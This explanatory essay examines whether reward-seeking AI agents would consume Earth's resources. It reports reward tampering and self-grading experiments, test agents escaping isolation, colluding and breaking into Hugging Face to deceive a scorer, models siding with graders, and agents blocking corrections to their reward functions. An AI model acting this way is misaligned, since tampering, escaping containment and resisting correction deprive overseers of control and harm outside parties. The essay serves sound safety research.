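If faster hardware shortened the laboratory agent's step from a second to a millisecond, the agent would receive a thousand times as many rewards per day. But its discount factor applies to steps, so its discounted total would still be 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. It would gain only if it discounted by clock time, or if it discounted very little and expected to lose the reward eventually. An agent that doesn't discount and expects the meter to last a million seconds would raise its total from a million to a billion.

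A planet-sized computer is a poor way to get faster steps, because signals take time to cross it. Light needs about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, so a step involving the whole surface could happen at most about 15 times a second. Light can cross a one-centimetre chip about 30 billion times a second. An agent that wanted frequent rewards would have good reason to keep the part that receives them small.

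More matter would help an agent that used it to make copies of itself, each receiving a reward of 1 per step, if the agent's goal counted the copies' rewards. AIXI's formula adds up only the rewards in its own input, so a million other machines at maximum reward would add nothing to its total. An agent whose goal covered every copy would value a million of them at 100 million, compared with 100 for a single machine. Its total would grow with each new copy despite the limit on each machine's reward, so it could have reason to acquire matter without limit. This goal doesn't follow from maximising one's own reward signal, so a designer would have to specify it or training would have to produce it.

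### More computing power

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, suggested an older version of the idea that a machine might consume the Earth for computing power. In his example, a machine given the task of solving the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers.

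Minsky's machine needs computing power to do its task. A wireheaded machine could give itself the reward for a proof without proving anything, so it needs computing power only to keep the reward.

The forum post *Prediction* extends the idea to almost any goal without a time limit. Its example is a machine that wants to fill the universe with worthless "squiggles". This machine would increase its own intelligence before making any squiggles, because a better plan could produce vastly more of them. It would also have to outsmart any rival superintelligence, and it could never be completely certain that none existed. The machine would therefore turn the Earth into a giant computer. It might kill everything alive to prevent interference, or the computers might take up all the room and make the planet too hot for life.

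Only part of this applies to the laboratory's agent. A rival could threaten its jammed meter, and more intelligence might help the agent deal with that threat. This holds even with a bounded reward, as long as the agent cares about later steps. But a better plan cannot raise the meter above 1, whereas it might give the squiggle machine a universe of squiggles instead of a planet of them. The author uses this difference to answer a commenter who raised discounting, arguing that even an impatient machine might wait for so large a gain. The laboratory's agent, whose meter is nearly secure, could gain only 0.01% by removing every remaining danger.

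Another commenter doubts that more intelligence is always useful. However clever a machine is, it won't beat a chess master if it gives a large enough handicap, such as a rook. A machine with a simple goal, such as existing for as long as possible, might soon learn nearly everything relevant to that goal. The commenter expects it to then turn most of the Earth into a factory instead of a computer, which would be no better for people.

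The same commenter adds that a larger computer, like a larger fortress, has more parts that could malfunction or revolt. The author answers that the machine could build spare parts and check everything twice. That helps most if the parts fail independently. If two independent checkers each miss a fault one time in a thousand, both will miss it one time in a million. But if they are copies of the same program, they may miss the same faults, in which case the second adds little.

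### More energy

The resource in Cohen and Hutter's argument about the camera is energy, which is useful even to an agent with a bounded reward, provided the agent gives weight to later steps.

The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which its author wrote with extensive AI assistance, compares such an agent to cancer. A tumour redirects the body's blood supply towards itself and evades the immune system. Similarly, a system that optimises a reward function would seize the hardware and electricity that sustain it and neutralise human oversight. The comparison illustrates how growth can destroy a host without hostility. But tumours grow because the cells that divide most leave the most descendants, whereas a planning agent would consider whether growth is worth the risk.

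The Earth's main source of energy is sunlight. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a solar flux of 1,360 watts per square metre. Averaged over the whole sphere this comes to a quarter as much, and the planet reflects about 30% of it. With a surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres,

absorbed sunlight = (1,360/4) × 0.7 × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts

This is about 5,900 times the rate at which people used energy in 2022.

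In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. For one bit the minimum is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, or 27°C, E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. All the sunlight that the Earth absorbs would therefore pay for about 4 × 10³⁷ erasures per second.

Modern computers use many orders of magnitude more energy than the Landauer limit, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025). *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts the energy for switching one gate in CMOS, the standard chip technology, at between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules. That is roughly 35,000 to 35 million times the limit. A simple 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so the same sunlight could power about 8 × 10²⁹ such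 operations per second. This figure excludes the energy for moving data. Fetching a single bit from main memory takes about 33 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

An agent that wanted more computation could gain a great deal from better chips. A thousandfold improvement in efficiency would provide as much computation as a thousandfold increase in power, without requiring any more land.

The Landauer limit also applies only to operations that don't preserve enough information about their inputs, as *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains. A computer that kept this information could in principle do more computation with each joule, so 4 × 10³⁷ is not an absolute ceiling on what sunlight could support.

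### Living matter as raw material

Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of about 1.7. Plants, mostly on land, hold some 450 billion tonnes of it. The carbon in living things makes up about one part in ten billion of the Earth's mass. With their water and other elements included, living things make up about four parts in ten billion.

Robert Freitas compared life with other sources of carbon in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), where "ecophagy" means the consumption of the biosphere. He put the dissolved carbon in the oceans at about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ kilograms and the carbon in the crust at about 10¹⁹ kilograms, roughly 70 and 18,000 times the carbon that Bar-On and colleagues find in living things. Silicon, which today's chips are based on, makes up 28% of the crust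 by weight but only 0.03% of the human body.

One advantage of living matter is its concentrated carbon, which makes up about 23% of its weight, compared with only 0.03% of crustal rock. It also supplies chemical energy, so Freitas expects carbon-based machines to treat it as a valuable ore. But coal is richer in carbon, and by his figures the world's coal contains roughly 9 to 18 times as much carbon as all living things.

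The energy in living matter is also modest. Freitas calculates that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules. Bar-On and colleagues later found half as much living carbon as he assumed, which reduces the total by about half. Either way, the Earth absorbs that much energy from the Sun in four to ten days. An agent that expected to last for years would get far more energy from the sunlight falling on a forest than from burning the trees.

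### Machines that consume biomass

Freitas estimated how fast self-replicating machines could turn the biosphere into copies of themselves. The smallest machine he considered has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in about 100 seconds. If nothing slowed the growth, its descendants would consume the biosphere in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

Limited energy would slow the conversion of living matter into computers. A kilogram of living matter yields roughly 10 megajoules and contains about 0.23 kilograms of carbon. Turning that carbon into diamond-like machinery would take about 23 megajoules, assuming 100 megajoules per kilogram of product. The machines would therefore need sunlight or some other energy source to complete the conversion.

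Heat sets a stricter limit. In Freitas's simple model, if the machines kept the Earth's average temperature at or below 300 K, their unrestricted growth would end once they had consumed about 0.001% of the biosphere. After that, each doubling would take about twice as long as the last, and the remaining 17 or so doublings would take about seven months in total. Keeping the extra warming to about 4°C would stretch the whole process to about 20 months, or about ten months using the lower modern figure for biomass.

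These times are for machines that stay cool enough to avoid attention, because Freitas wanted to know how early people could detect them. An agent that had already overcome human resistance could let the planet get hotter. Freitas expects that the machines could no longer use chemistry in solution above the boiling point of water. At that temperature, the final doubling would take about 12 days instead of about 19 months.

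Much more efficient machines could finish faster, but Freitas knew of no design that efficient. He also thought that machines able to digest every kind of living matter would take a long and deliberate effort to build, and were highly unlikely to arise by accident. Nobody has built such a machine, so the calculation estimates what physics would allow and isn't evidence that an AI could do it.

In another of his scenarios, machines made of silicon, aluminium, iron and other common elements could spread over bare rock and run on sunlight. At 30% efficiency, they could turn the top centimetre of all the Earth's land into machinery in about 2.6 years. This would kill everything that grew there, even though the machines would not need living matter or its carbon.

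### Heat, land and light

An agent could also destroy the biosphere with far more ordinary equipment. Almost all the energy that a machine uses ends up as heat, whether it runs a computer or a pump, and the Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space. The power that a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so

new temperature = old temperature × (1 + added heat/absorbed sunlight)^(1/4)

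The Earth radiates heat to space like a body at about 255 K, its effective temperature. If the planet had to radiate twice as much heat, its effective temperature would rise to 255 × 2^(1/4), or about 303 K. The surface is warmer, at about 288 K, because the atmosphere traps heat. If the atmosphere kept the same properties, the surface temperature would rise in the same proportion, to about 342 K, or 69°C.

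Life would be threatened long before that. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which rapid warming of about 6 K might collapse global biodiversity. The planet could start to lose its water at a surface temperature of 330 K, give or take 10 K.

| Surface temperature | Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Added heat in watts | Compared with human energy use in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 294 K (6 K warmer) | 8.6% | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | About 500 times |
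| 330 K (42 K warmer) | 72% | 8.8 × 10¹⁶ | About 4,300 times |
| 342 K (54 K warmer) | 100% | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | About 5,900 times |

The model leaves out changes to the atmosphere, so Balbi and Lingam think it underestimates warming. For the industrial regions of the United States and western Europe in 2100, it predicts 0.36 K of warming from waste heat, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 K in detailed climate simulations.

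If human energy use kept growing at 2% a year, it would take about 315 years to grow 500-fold. An agent that started from today's world total and doubled it every year would take nine years. Annual doubling is speculative, but power stations and data centres already exist. The scenario depends on an agent that controls industry and wants much more power than people use now, and it doesn't require microscopic replicators.

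Solar power on the ground heats the planet less than nuclear power or fossil fuels, because the Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. But dark panels absorb light that the Earth would otherwise have reflected into space. In the model, perfectly black panels over a fifth of the Earth's surface would warm it by about 6 K. Panels over the whole surface would warm it by about 27 K and leave plants no light. To get more solar power than this, an agent would have to bring in extra sunlight from space, which would add more heat.

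Solar panels would also kill whatever they shaded, even if they stayed cool. By Freitas's figures, plants and other photosynthetic life capture only about 0.1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. An agent that wanted power would have no use for the plants, but it would want the land they grow on for its panels.

### Building in space

The need to shed heat also gives an agent a reason to leave Earth. A commenter on *Prediction* argues that a planet is a bad shape for a computer, because a sphere has the smallest surface for its volume and so sheds heat poorly. Computers in orbit around the Sun could use its light directly and take their materials from the asteroids.

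The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, more than three billion times what the Earth absorbs. Computers in space could also run colder. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls with temperature, so at that limit a joule could erase ten times as many bits at 30 K as at 300 K. But a radiator at 30 K needs 10,000 times the area of one at 300 K to shed the same power, so cold computing would take a great deal of material.

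The difficulty in leaving the Earth is building factories that can mine, repair and reproduce themselves in space without supplies from Earth, which nobody has done. The energy needed is not a serious obstacle, because lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, less than Freitas assumes for building a kilogram of machinery.

*Prediction* accepts that a structure around the Sun may be best in the long run, but expects the agent to turn the Earth's surface into computers first. It suggests powering them with the Earth's internal heat. This would supply little power, because the heat reaches the surface at about 0.05 watts per square metre, or some 2.6 × 10¹³ watts in total, only slightly more than people already use. The suggestion that the Earth comes first is more convincing, since the agent's first factories, mines and power stations would all be here. The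 biosphere is therefore most exposed during the early build-up, and an agent in a hurry would have more reason to push that build-up to the limits of heat and land.

Moving into space would not necessarily spare the Earth, because collectors closer to the Sun could block its light. The agent could avoid this by leaving a permanent band open. If the collectors formed a sphere at Mercury's distance, a band wide enough to keep the whole disc of the Sun visible from Earth all year would take up about 0.7% of the sphere. An agent that values only its reward signal would need a reason to give up even that small share.

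## Do today's AI systems pursue their own reward?

An agent would cover the Earth with solar panels for the sake of its reward signal only if it valued that signal and kept valuing it. Developers don't write this goal into language models, the neural networks behind most of today's AI agents. A language model first learns to predict text during pretraining. Developers then train it further by rewarding it on tasks such as answering questions and writing programs. If a model pursues its reward, it must have acquired that goal during training.

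### What reward does to a network

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that training probably won't give an AI system the goal of getting reward. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. The laboratory's agent would fit this definition if it preferred idle benches with the meter jammed at 1 to busy benches with the meter unplugged.

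Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In a simple one called REINFORCE, the adjustment after each action is

change in network = step size × (reward − baseline) × direction that makes the action more likely

where the baseline can be a running average of recent rewards. If the laboratory's agent has been averaging 0.6, an action that earns 0.9 becomes more likely and one that earns 0.2 becomes less likely. The reward only sets the size and sign of the adjustment. The network doesn't have to receive the number or represent it, whereas AIXI's formula ranks actions by expected reward and nothing else.

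Turner illustrates this with a robot that puts rubbish in a bin. Each time it does, a person presses a button that gives it a reward. At that moment the network is processing the rubbish, the bin and its own arm, so the reward adjusts the network in a way that strengthens its ways of finding and moving rubbish. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would only make it press the button more often in future. Nothing in its training has made it want such adjustments, so Turner sees no reason why it would press the button.

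Perhaps the robot happened to have an early thought about reward, which grew stronger along with the rest. Turner replies that if the robot works in a blue room, a thought about blue walls could have grown stronger too, and nobody expects it to end up caring about blue walls.

Training selects networks that get a lot of reward, but if the reward comes exactly when rubbish reaches the bin, training selects just as strongly for getting rubbish into the bin. A network that cares about rubbish will then do as well as one that cares about reward. Once the robot cares about rubbish, it has the realistic agent's reason to leave the button alone, since a successor that wanted to press buttons would move less rubbish.

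Textbook theorems guarantee that some learning methods end with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner thinks these theorems don't apply to real agents, because they assume far more exploration than a real agent can survive. By the same logic, he says, a person's brain would force them to cross the world for a drug they had never tried. A robot that pressed its reward button by accident early in training would become more likely to press it again, so he proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

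Turner does expect capable agents to have some interest in reward, though a weaker, secondary one. A person who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, for example, may strengthen that thought. A secondary interest would matter less to the argument about the biosphere, because an agent with other values might not expand just to make its reward a tiny bit more secure.

### When scores and tasks come apart

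Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on human ratings, disagreed in a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that a system that understands the world well will usually get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should move it towards choosing actions that way. He added in a later comment that a system would learn to want the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition.

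Another commenter, Steve Byrnes, replied that early experience matters. If reward and task completion go together in the first examples a system sees, it might come to want either or both. A capable system that mostly wanted to complete the task could then avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

A comment by Lukas Finnveden suggests that the disagreement depends on how often pursuing reward differs from doing the task. If the two differ only when an agent seizes control of the reward, an agent that cares about the task may never lose reward for it during training. But if human raters make small mistakes all the time, an agent can nearly always earn slightly more reward by considering what the rater will like.

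If the laboratory's agent earned a reward of 0.60 per step by aiming at good experiments and 0.62 by aiming at whatever the meter will register, training would keep nudging it towards the second aim, even if it had never touched the camera. Byrnes points out that the agent might still not adopt that aim, because other features of training can favour a policy that earns slightly less.

Language models today are closer to Finnveden's second case. Developers train them on tens of thousands of tasks, using a program that checks only the result. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says in the Hindustan Times that there are too many tasks for anyone to ensure each is hard to cheat on. If a model writes software that games the tests, training reinforces all the steps that led to it. She concludes that developers are often, in effect, training their best models to cheat.

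Another difference is that Turner's robot begins its training with no idea of reward, while a language model has already read about rewards, graders and machines that try to maximise their scores. The model can therefore think about reward from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts if they lead to higher scores. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. He has since accepted that this prior knowledge makes the pursuit of reward more likely than he had supposed, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to make reward a model's main goal.

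According to the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner agrees in the case of AIXI, which maximises reward by definition. A trained language model's goal can't be established by definition, because nobody writes it down.

### Models that can set their own reward

Researchers can test whether a model pursues its own reward by giving it access to that reward. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) trained a version of the company's model Claude on tasks in which it could gain by misbehaving, beginning with flattery, to see whether it would go on to edit the code that computed its own reward.

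In one experiment, a language model edited its own reward code in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Editing the reward code is wireheading, so the experiment shows that a language model can move from flattery to tampering without being trained on tampering. The low rate is evidence against the model having reward as a strong goal. A model that valued its reward above everything else, and knew that it could edit the code, should have done so nearly every time.

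Tampering can become much more common when it is easy and training rewards it directly. Africa and Ting begin with a short proof. They assume that an agent can always take a tampering action that yields a reward of 1, while honest work yields at most some smaller amount r. Tampering at every step earns 1/(1 − γ), the most that any agent can get. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does as well as possible earns at most

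r + γ/(1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − r, whatever the discount factor, so even an agent that counted only the present step should tamper. For the laboratory's agent, with r at 0.6, each step of honest work would lose at least 0.4. The proof is simple because it assumes that tampering sacrifices no reward, always works and is always available, which leaves out all the factors that weighed against tampering in the earlier examples.

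Africa and Ting then created these conditions for two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models did single-digit arithmetic, summarised news articles in one sentence, and judged whether film reviews were positive. The researchers trained them with REINFORCE for 500 rounds on each task, in three versions. In the control version, an outside measure of quality set the reward. In the "honest" version, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "self-grade" version, the model's own grade was the reward.

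In the self-grade version, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of those summaries was about 0.05. In the control version, both figures were about 0.20. The model had learned to give itself top marks and had largely stopped learning to summarise.

Only part of this came from control over the reward. In the honest version, where the models gained nothing from a high grade, they still graded summaries about 0.55 above their quality. When the grade became the reward, the gap grew to about 0.92. Control over the reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37, and the rest is ordinary overconfidence. The gap was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and wirehead at the same time.

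This is wireheading on the broad definition, because the models controlled the measurement, but it doesn't show that reward was their goal. Under REINFORCE, a model that happens to write a high grade becomes more likely to write one again, which is the kind of habit Turner describes. The researchers could have tested for a lasting goal by removing the self-grading and watching whether the models tried to get it back, but they didn't. The models were also small, and tampering required writing only one number.

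Cutting the link between the grade and the reward removed the extra inflation in this case, but Africa and Ting warn that it might not be enough for a model that understands its situation. Such a model could inflate its grades because it expects them to affect whether people trust or deploy it.

### Does a model side with its grader?

Behaviour alone often doesn't reveal what a model is aiming at. One well-known program was trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It turned out to have learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, because both aims produced the same behaviour throughout training. Similarly, a model that aims for its grader's approval behaves exactly like one that aims to help its user, as long as the grader rewards helping the user.

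In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. They further trained models on invented documents that changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards. They then set tasks in which the grader's supposed preference conflicted with what the user or developer wanted, and counted how often the model followed each. In the laboratory, the documents might say that the meter rewards tidy notebooks, while the director asks for an experiment that would leave the notebooks messy.

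The researchers tested copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Apollo Research, where most of them work, reports that these copies often sided with the grader on both coding and alignment tasks, and tended to do so more often as training went on. The released version of o3 did so less often, possibly because of later safety training.

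This experiment comes closest, among those on language models, to showing that models have reward as a goal. The task and the user stayed the same, but the models' beliefs about the grader influenced what they did. A habit of completing tasks doesn't explain this result, because a model completing the task as the user wanted would have ignored the grader. The result fits Christiano's prediction that training favours systems that work out what will earn reward.

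But the models did not interfere with the grading, so this isn't wireheading. The result also doesn't show that they cared about anything beyond the task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward in the current episode, meaning a single run or task. Such an AI would have no reason to build defences to protect next year's reward. According to the post, other, similar motives are at least about as plausible as wanting reward in particular, and they carry different risks.

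A model might also try to please its grader as a means to something else, such as keeping its present goals, if it expects that a low score would lead its developers to change them. Asking the model is not a reliable way to learn its motive. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that responded to almost any question about reward by reasoning at length about what the questioner wanted it to think. That reasoning could support nearly any interpretation.

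Several leading models have written during training, without special prompting, about what a grader would reward. Even a plain sentence such as "this will get a higher reward" is ambiguous. It might mean only that the answer is good, or it might repeat a common idea about how AI systems think.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent model for internal research, could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another and from the internet.

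About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices to study the incident. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its own technical report that they broke into parts of Hugging Face's working systems between 11 and 13 July.

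Because of a mistake in the test, many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the exchange of messages when OpenAI let them work longer.

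Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the flaw. METR found that submitting the flag would have been enough to pass. But the agents had read a paper about the test and believed that a second check would examine the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag without using the flaw. OpenAI wasn't using such a check. The agents spent the following days trying to find a general way to deceive the check they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

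METR used AI systems to classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
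| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions more, and says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding answers online. The two accounts don't conflict much, since most of the agents pursued both aims.

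By the definitions used here, an agent that gets a correct flag in an unintended way is gaming the specification, because the flag check works as designed but does not measure what OpenAI cared about. An agent that tries to change the grading program or falsify the record a grader will read is attempting to wirehead.

During the period METR studied, the agents made some progress towards a general way to deceive the scorer but never found one. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the records it examined, all of them small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on.

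The evidence for a lasting goal of reward is weaker. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing by volunteering for experiments that might end their run, so that the remaining agents could learn how the scorer worked. One agent that could still do a lot more work hesitated before agreeing. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero," because it had already seen a flag that it wasn't supposed to have. Even so, an agent that valued only its own score should have kept even a 1% chance of passing instead of giving it up for nothing.

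OpenAI trains its models to work together using a special tool, and it suggests that these agents cooperated because they carried the habit over to a setting where they were supposed to work alone. A less simple explanation is that the agents may have valued the scores of all the agents like them. An agent with that goal could want ever more matter for new copies. However, only 21 of the 100 agents gave helping others as a reason for joining, and other agents guarded their own results. One removed its experiment minutes before submitting because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

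The agents also showed little of the concern about human interference that the argument about the biosphere predicts. METR found that they often reasoned about getting past automated checks but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people, though it says its searches could have missed stronger examples. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one dismissed the problem with the words "task impossible, peers doing it." Hardly any considered warning a person about what the others were doing, and none gave a warning.

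### Goal or habit?

METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour, but OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that cheating had increased over the relevant runs. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original and copied it into its answer. The copy earned a reward, so training made the behaviour more likely.

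Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website didn't let it set one. It searched its environment, gained control of the machine and changed the time directly, and it also received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs, and that agents' improvised communication became more serious.

These examples fit Turner's account of habits well. A model that has often earned reward by searching its surroundings when it is stuck will search again when it gets an impossible task. It doesn't need to value the reward, just as the robot doesn't need to value the button. The agents pursued a passing score even though OpenAI was testing the models, not training them, so the score would not have changed their networks.

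However, habits alone do not easily explain how the agents pursued the score. They formed a theory about a check that didn't exist, planned to deceive it and organised experiments to learn more about it. Nobody could have rewarded them for those particular steps before. They were applying general skills to get a pass, which means they were planning for a score, at least for the duration of the task. This is more than specification gaming by trial and error, but much less than wanting reward for ever.

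OpenAI then tested whether the behaviour would persist when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in its products, which tell the models to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, their tendency to break into other systems during the test fell by a factor of more than 100. A few lines of instructions would not remove a fixed goal of reward, although an agent with such a goal might behave better if it took the instructions as a sign that someone was watching. The improvement came from the change of setting, not from further training, so whatever produced the behaviour was presumably still present in the networks.

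### Two readings of the incident

In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks on AI risk, Christiano treats incidents like this as part of an escalating conflict between people and the AI systems they build. Rob Wiblin's introduction to the published text summarises Christiano's view that present training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. On this view, the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

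Christiano thinks that if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be about 50%. He says that no quantitative model supports this figure and that any number is a subjective opinion.

Without the two missing elements, a wish for high scores doesn't support the planetary argument. An agent that wants to pass its present test may see a scorer as an obstacle, but it has no reason to mind what people do after the test, whereas an agent that wants to keep its reward for years has to worry about everyone who could take it away. For Christiano's account to lead to the loss of the biosphere, training would have to make a model care about its scores over a longer period, or the model would have to acquire some other long-term goal. The incident shows that agents can organise an attack for the sake of a score, but it isn't evidence that either change has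 begun.

A sceptical essay in Social Europe accepts that training on scores caused the trouble, but its author sees no compelling evidence that better trained and better monitored models would escape human control. In the author's view, the laboratories have produced "distorted intelligence". Reinforcement learning pushes models towards imperfect measures such as user approval and test results, and each new round of training may damage abilities the model already had. The author compares the models to a car with an impressive engine and faulty steering and brakes, and calls for simpler measures and models that each do one clearly defined kind of work.

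The author admits that models are too complex and opaque for anyone to know whether training distorts them in this way. The comparison with a faulty car explains why the agents did not stop, but it fits less well with how they carried on, because hundreds of them divided up the work, built on one another's results and found weaknesses the companies concerned had not known about. It is also unclear whether narrower work would have prevented the attack, since ExploitGym was already a narrow task with a simple measure of success. The agents left the task because they could not complete it but kept trying to pass.

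## Can an agent be built that does not want to tamper?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to reach or deceive a scorer. Engineers could respond by isolating or encrypting their scorers, but Everitt and colleagues do not expect such defences to keep working as agents become more capable, so they look for designs that remove the motive to tamper. If such a design worked, the laboratory's agent would have no reason to tamper with the meter even if it knew the password.

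### Drawing the routes to reward

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to compare agent designs. These diagrams show what an agent can affect and what it could have reason to affect. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what can influence what. A dotted arrow into a square marks information the agent has when it makes that decision.

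In a diagram of the laboratory, today's decision has arrows to tomorrow's benches and to tomorrow's version of the meter's program. Both of these have arrows to tomorrow's reward, because the reading depends on what happens at the benches and on how the program scores it. The agent can therefore raise its reward by two routes:

decision → benches → reward

decision → meter's program → reward

The designers want the agent to get reward only through experiments at the benches, but a standard reward maximiser uses whichever route yields more reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a program that always returns 1 yields a total discounted reward of 100, compared with 60 for experiments.

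An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. The meter's program lies on such a path, so the agent may have a reason to change it. The diagram doesn't prove that the agent has such a reason, because an arrow means only that influence is possible. For example, if the program already returned 1 for every input, the agent would gain nothing by changing it.

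Diagrams are therefore more useful for ruling out motives than for proving them. If designers can remove every path through the meter's program, the agent has no reason to change that program, however capable it becomes.

The agent still has a weaker motive to alter things that affect the reward only through its own later decisions. Suppose it plans its experiments using a thermometer that is not connected to the meter. The agent may want to repair the thermometer to learn more from it, but gains nothing from a false reading.

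### Scoring tomorrow by today's rules

Current-reward-function optimisation removes the path through the meter's program by changing which version of the program does the scoring. Schmidhuber proposed the idea for his Gödel machine. Leaving out the discount factor, a standard agent maximises

sum over future steps t of R(state at t, program at t)

where R is the score that a program gives to a state. A current-reward-function agent maximises

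sum over future steps t of R(state at t, program now)

For each plan, the agent predicts the states that would follow and scores them with the current program. It takes the first action of the best plan, then repeats the calculation at the next step with whatever program is in place by then. The agent can't influence the program it is using now, because that program was in place before it acted.

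If the laboratory's agent works this way, it gains nothing by adopting a meter program that rewards idleness, because today's program scores idle benches at 0. It also gains nothing by overwriting the memory cell that holds the latest reading, because the calculation no longer uses the stored number.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the idea on a grid that borrows a rule from the puzzle game Baba Is You. Words on the grid state what earns reward, and the agent can push them around. The user wants diamonds, but the grid holds more rocks than diamonds, so an agent can earn more by changing the rule and collecting rocks. A standard agent quickly learned to do this, and it collected more reward but far fewer diamonds than the current-reward-function agent, which left the rule alone.

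The agent needs what the researchers call query access, the ability to find out how the reward function would score a state that hasn't happened. They expect query access to be fairly easy to add to most systems that plan with a model of the world. It may be harder to add to model-free systems, which learn from experience what actions earn reward without predicting the states that follow.

Their own test did use a model-free agent, which learned separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds it would bring to the goal. The current rule determined which estimate it maximised. This works if designers can list in advance everything that a reward function might count, which is easy for rocks and diamonds but much harder for useful research.

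### Letting people correct the reward function

An agent that uses its current reward function to evaluate future outcomes may also want to keep that function. Everitt and colleagues distinguish between agents that consider how changing their reward function would alter their later behaviour and agents that ignore this. The first kind is the realistic agent from the work on self-modification.

Suppose the laboratory's meter mistakenly scores trivial experiments at 0.9 and important ones at 0.6. Tomorrow the technicians will install a corrected program that scores trivial experiments at 0.1. The realistic agent predicts that it will then switch to important experiments, which today's program scores at 60 in total. If it blocks the correction, it can continue with trivial experiments, which today's program scores at 90 in total. It therefore has a reason to block the correction, even though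 it does not want to rewrite the program itself.

The agent that ignores the change always plans as if it will keep running trivial experiments, whatever the technicians do. It values the future at 90 with or without the correction, so it has no reason to interfere. Once the technicians have installed the new program, the agent uses it to score plans and switches to important experiments.

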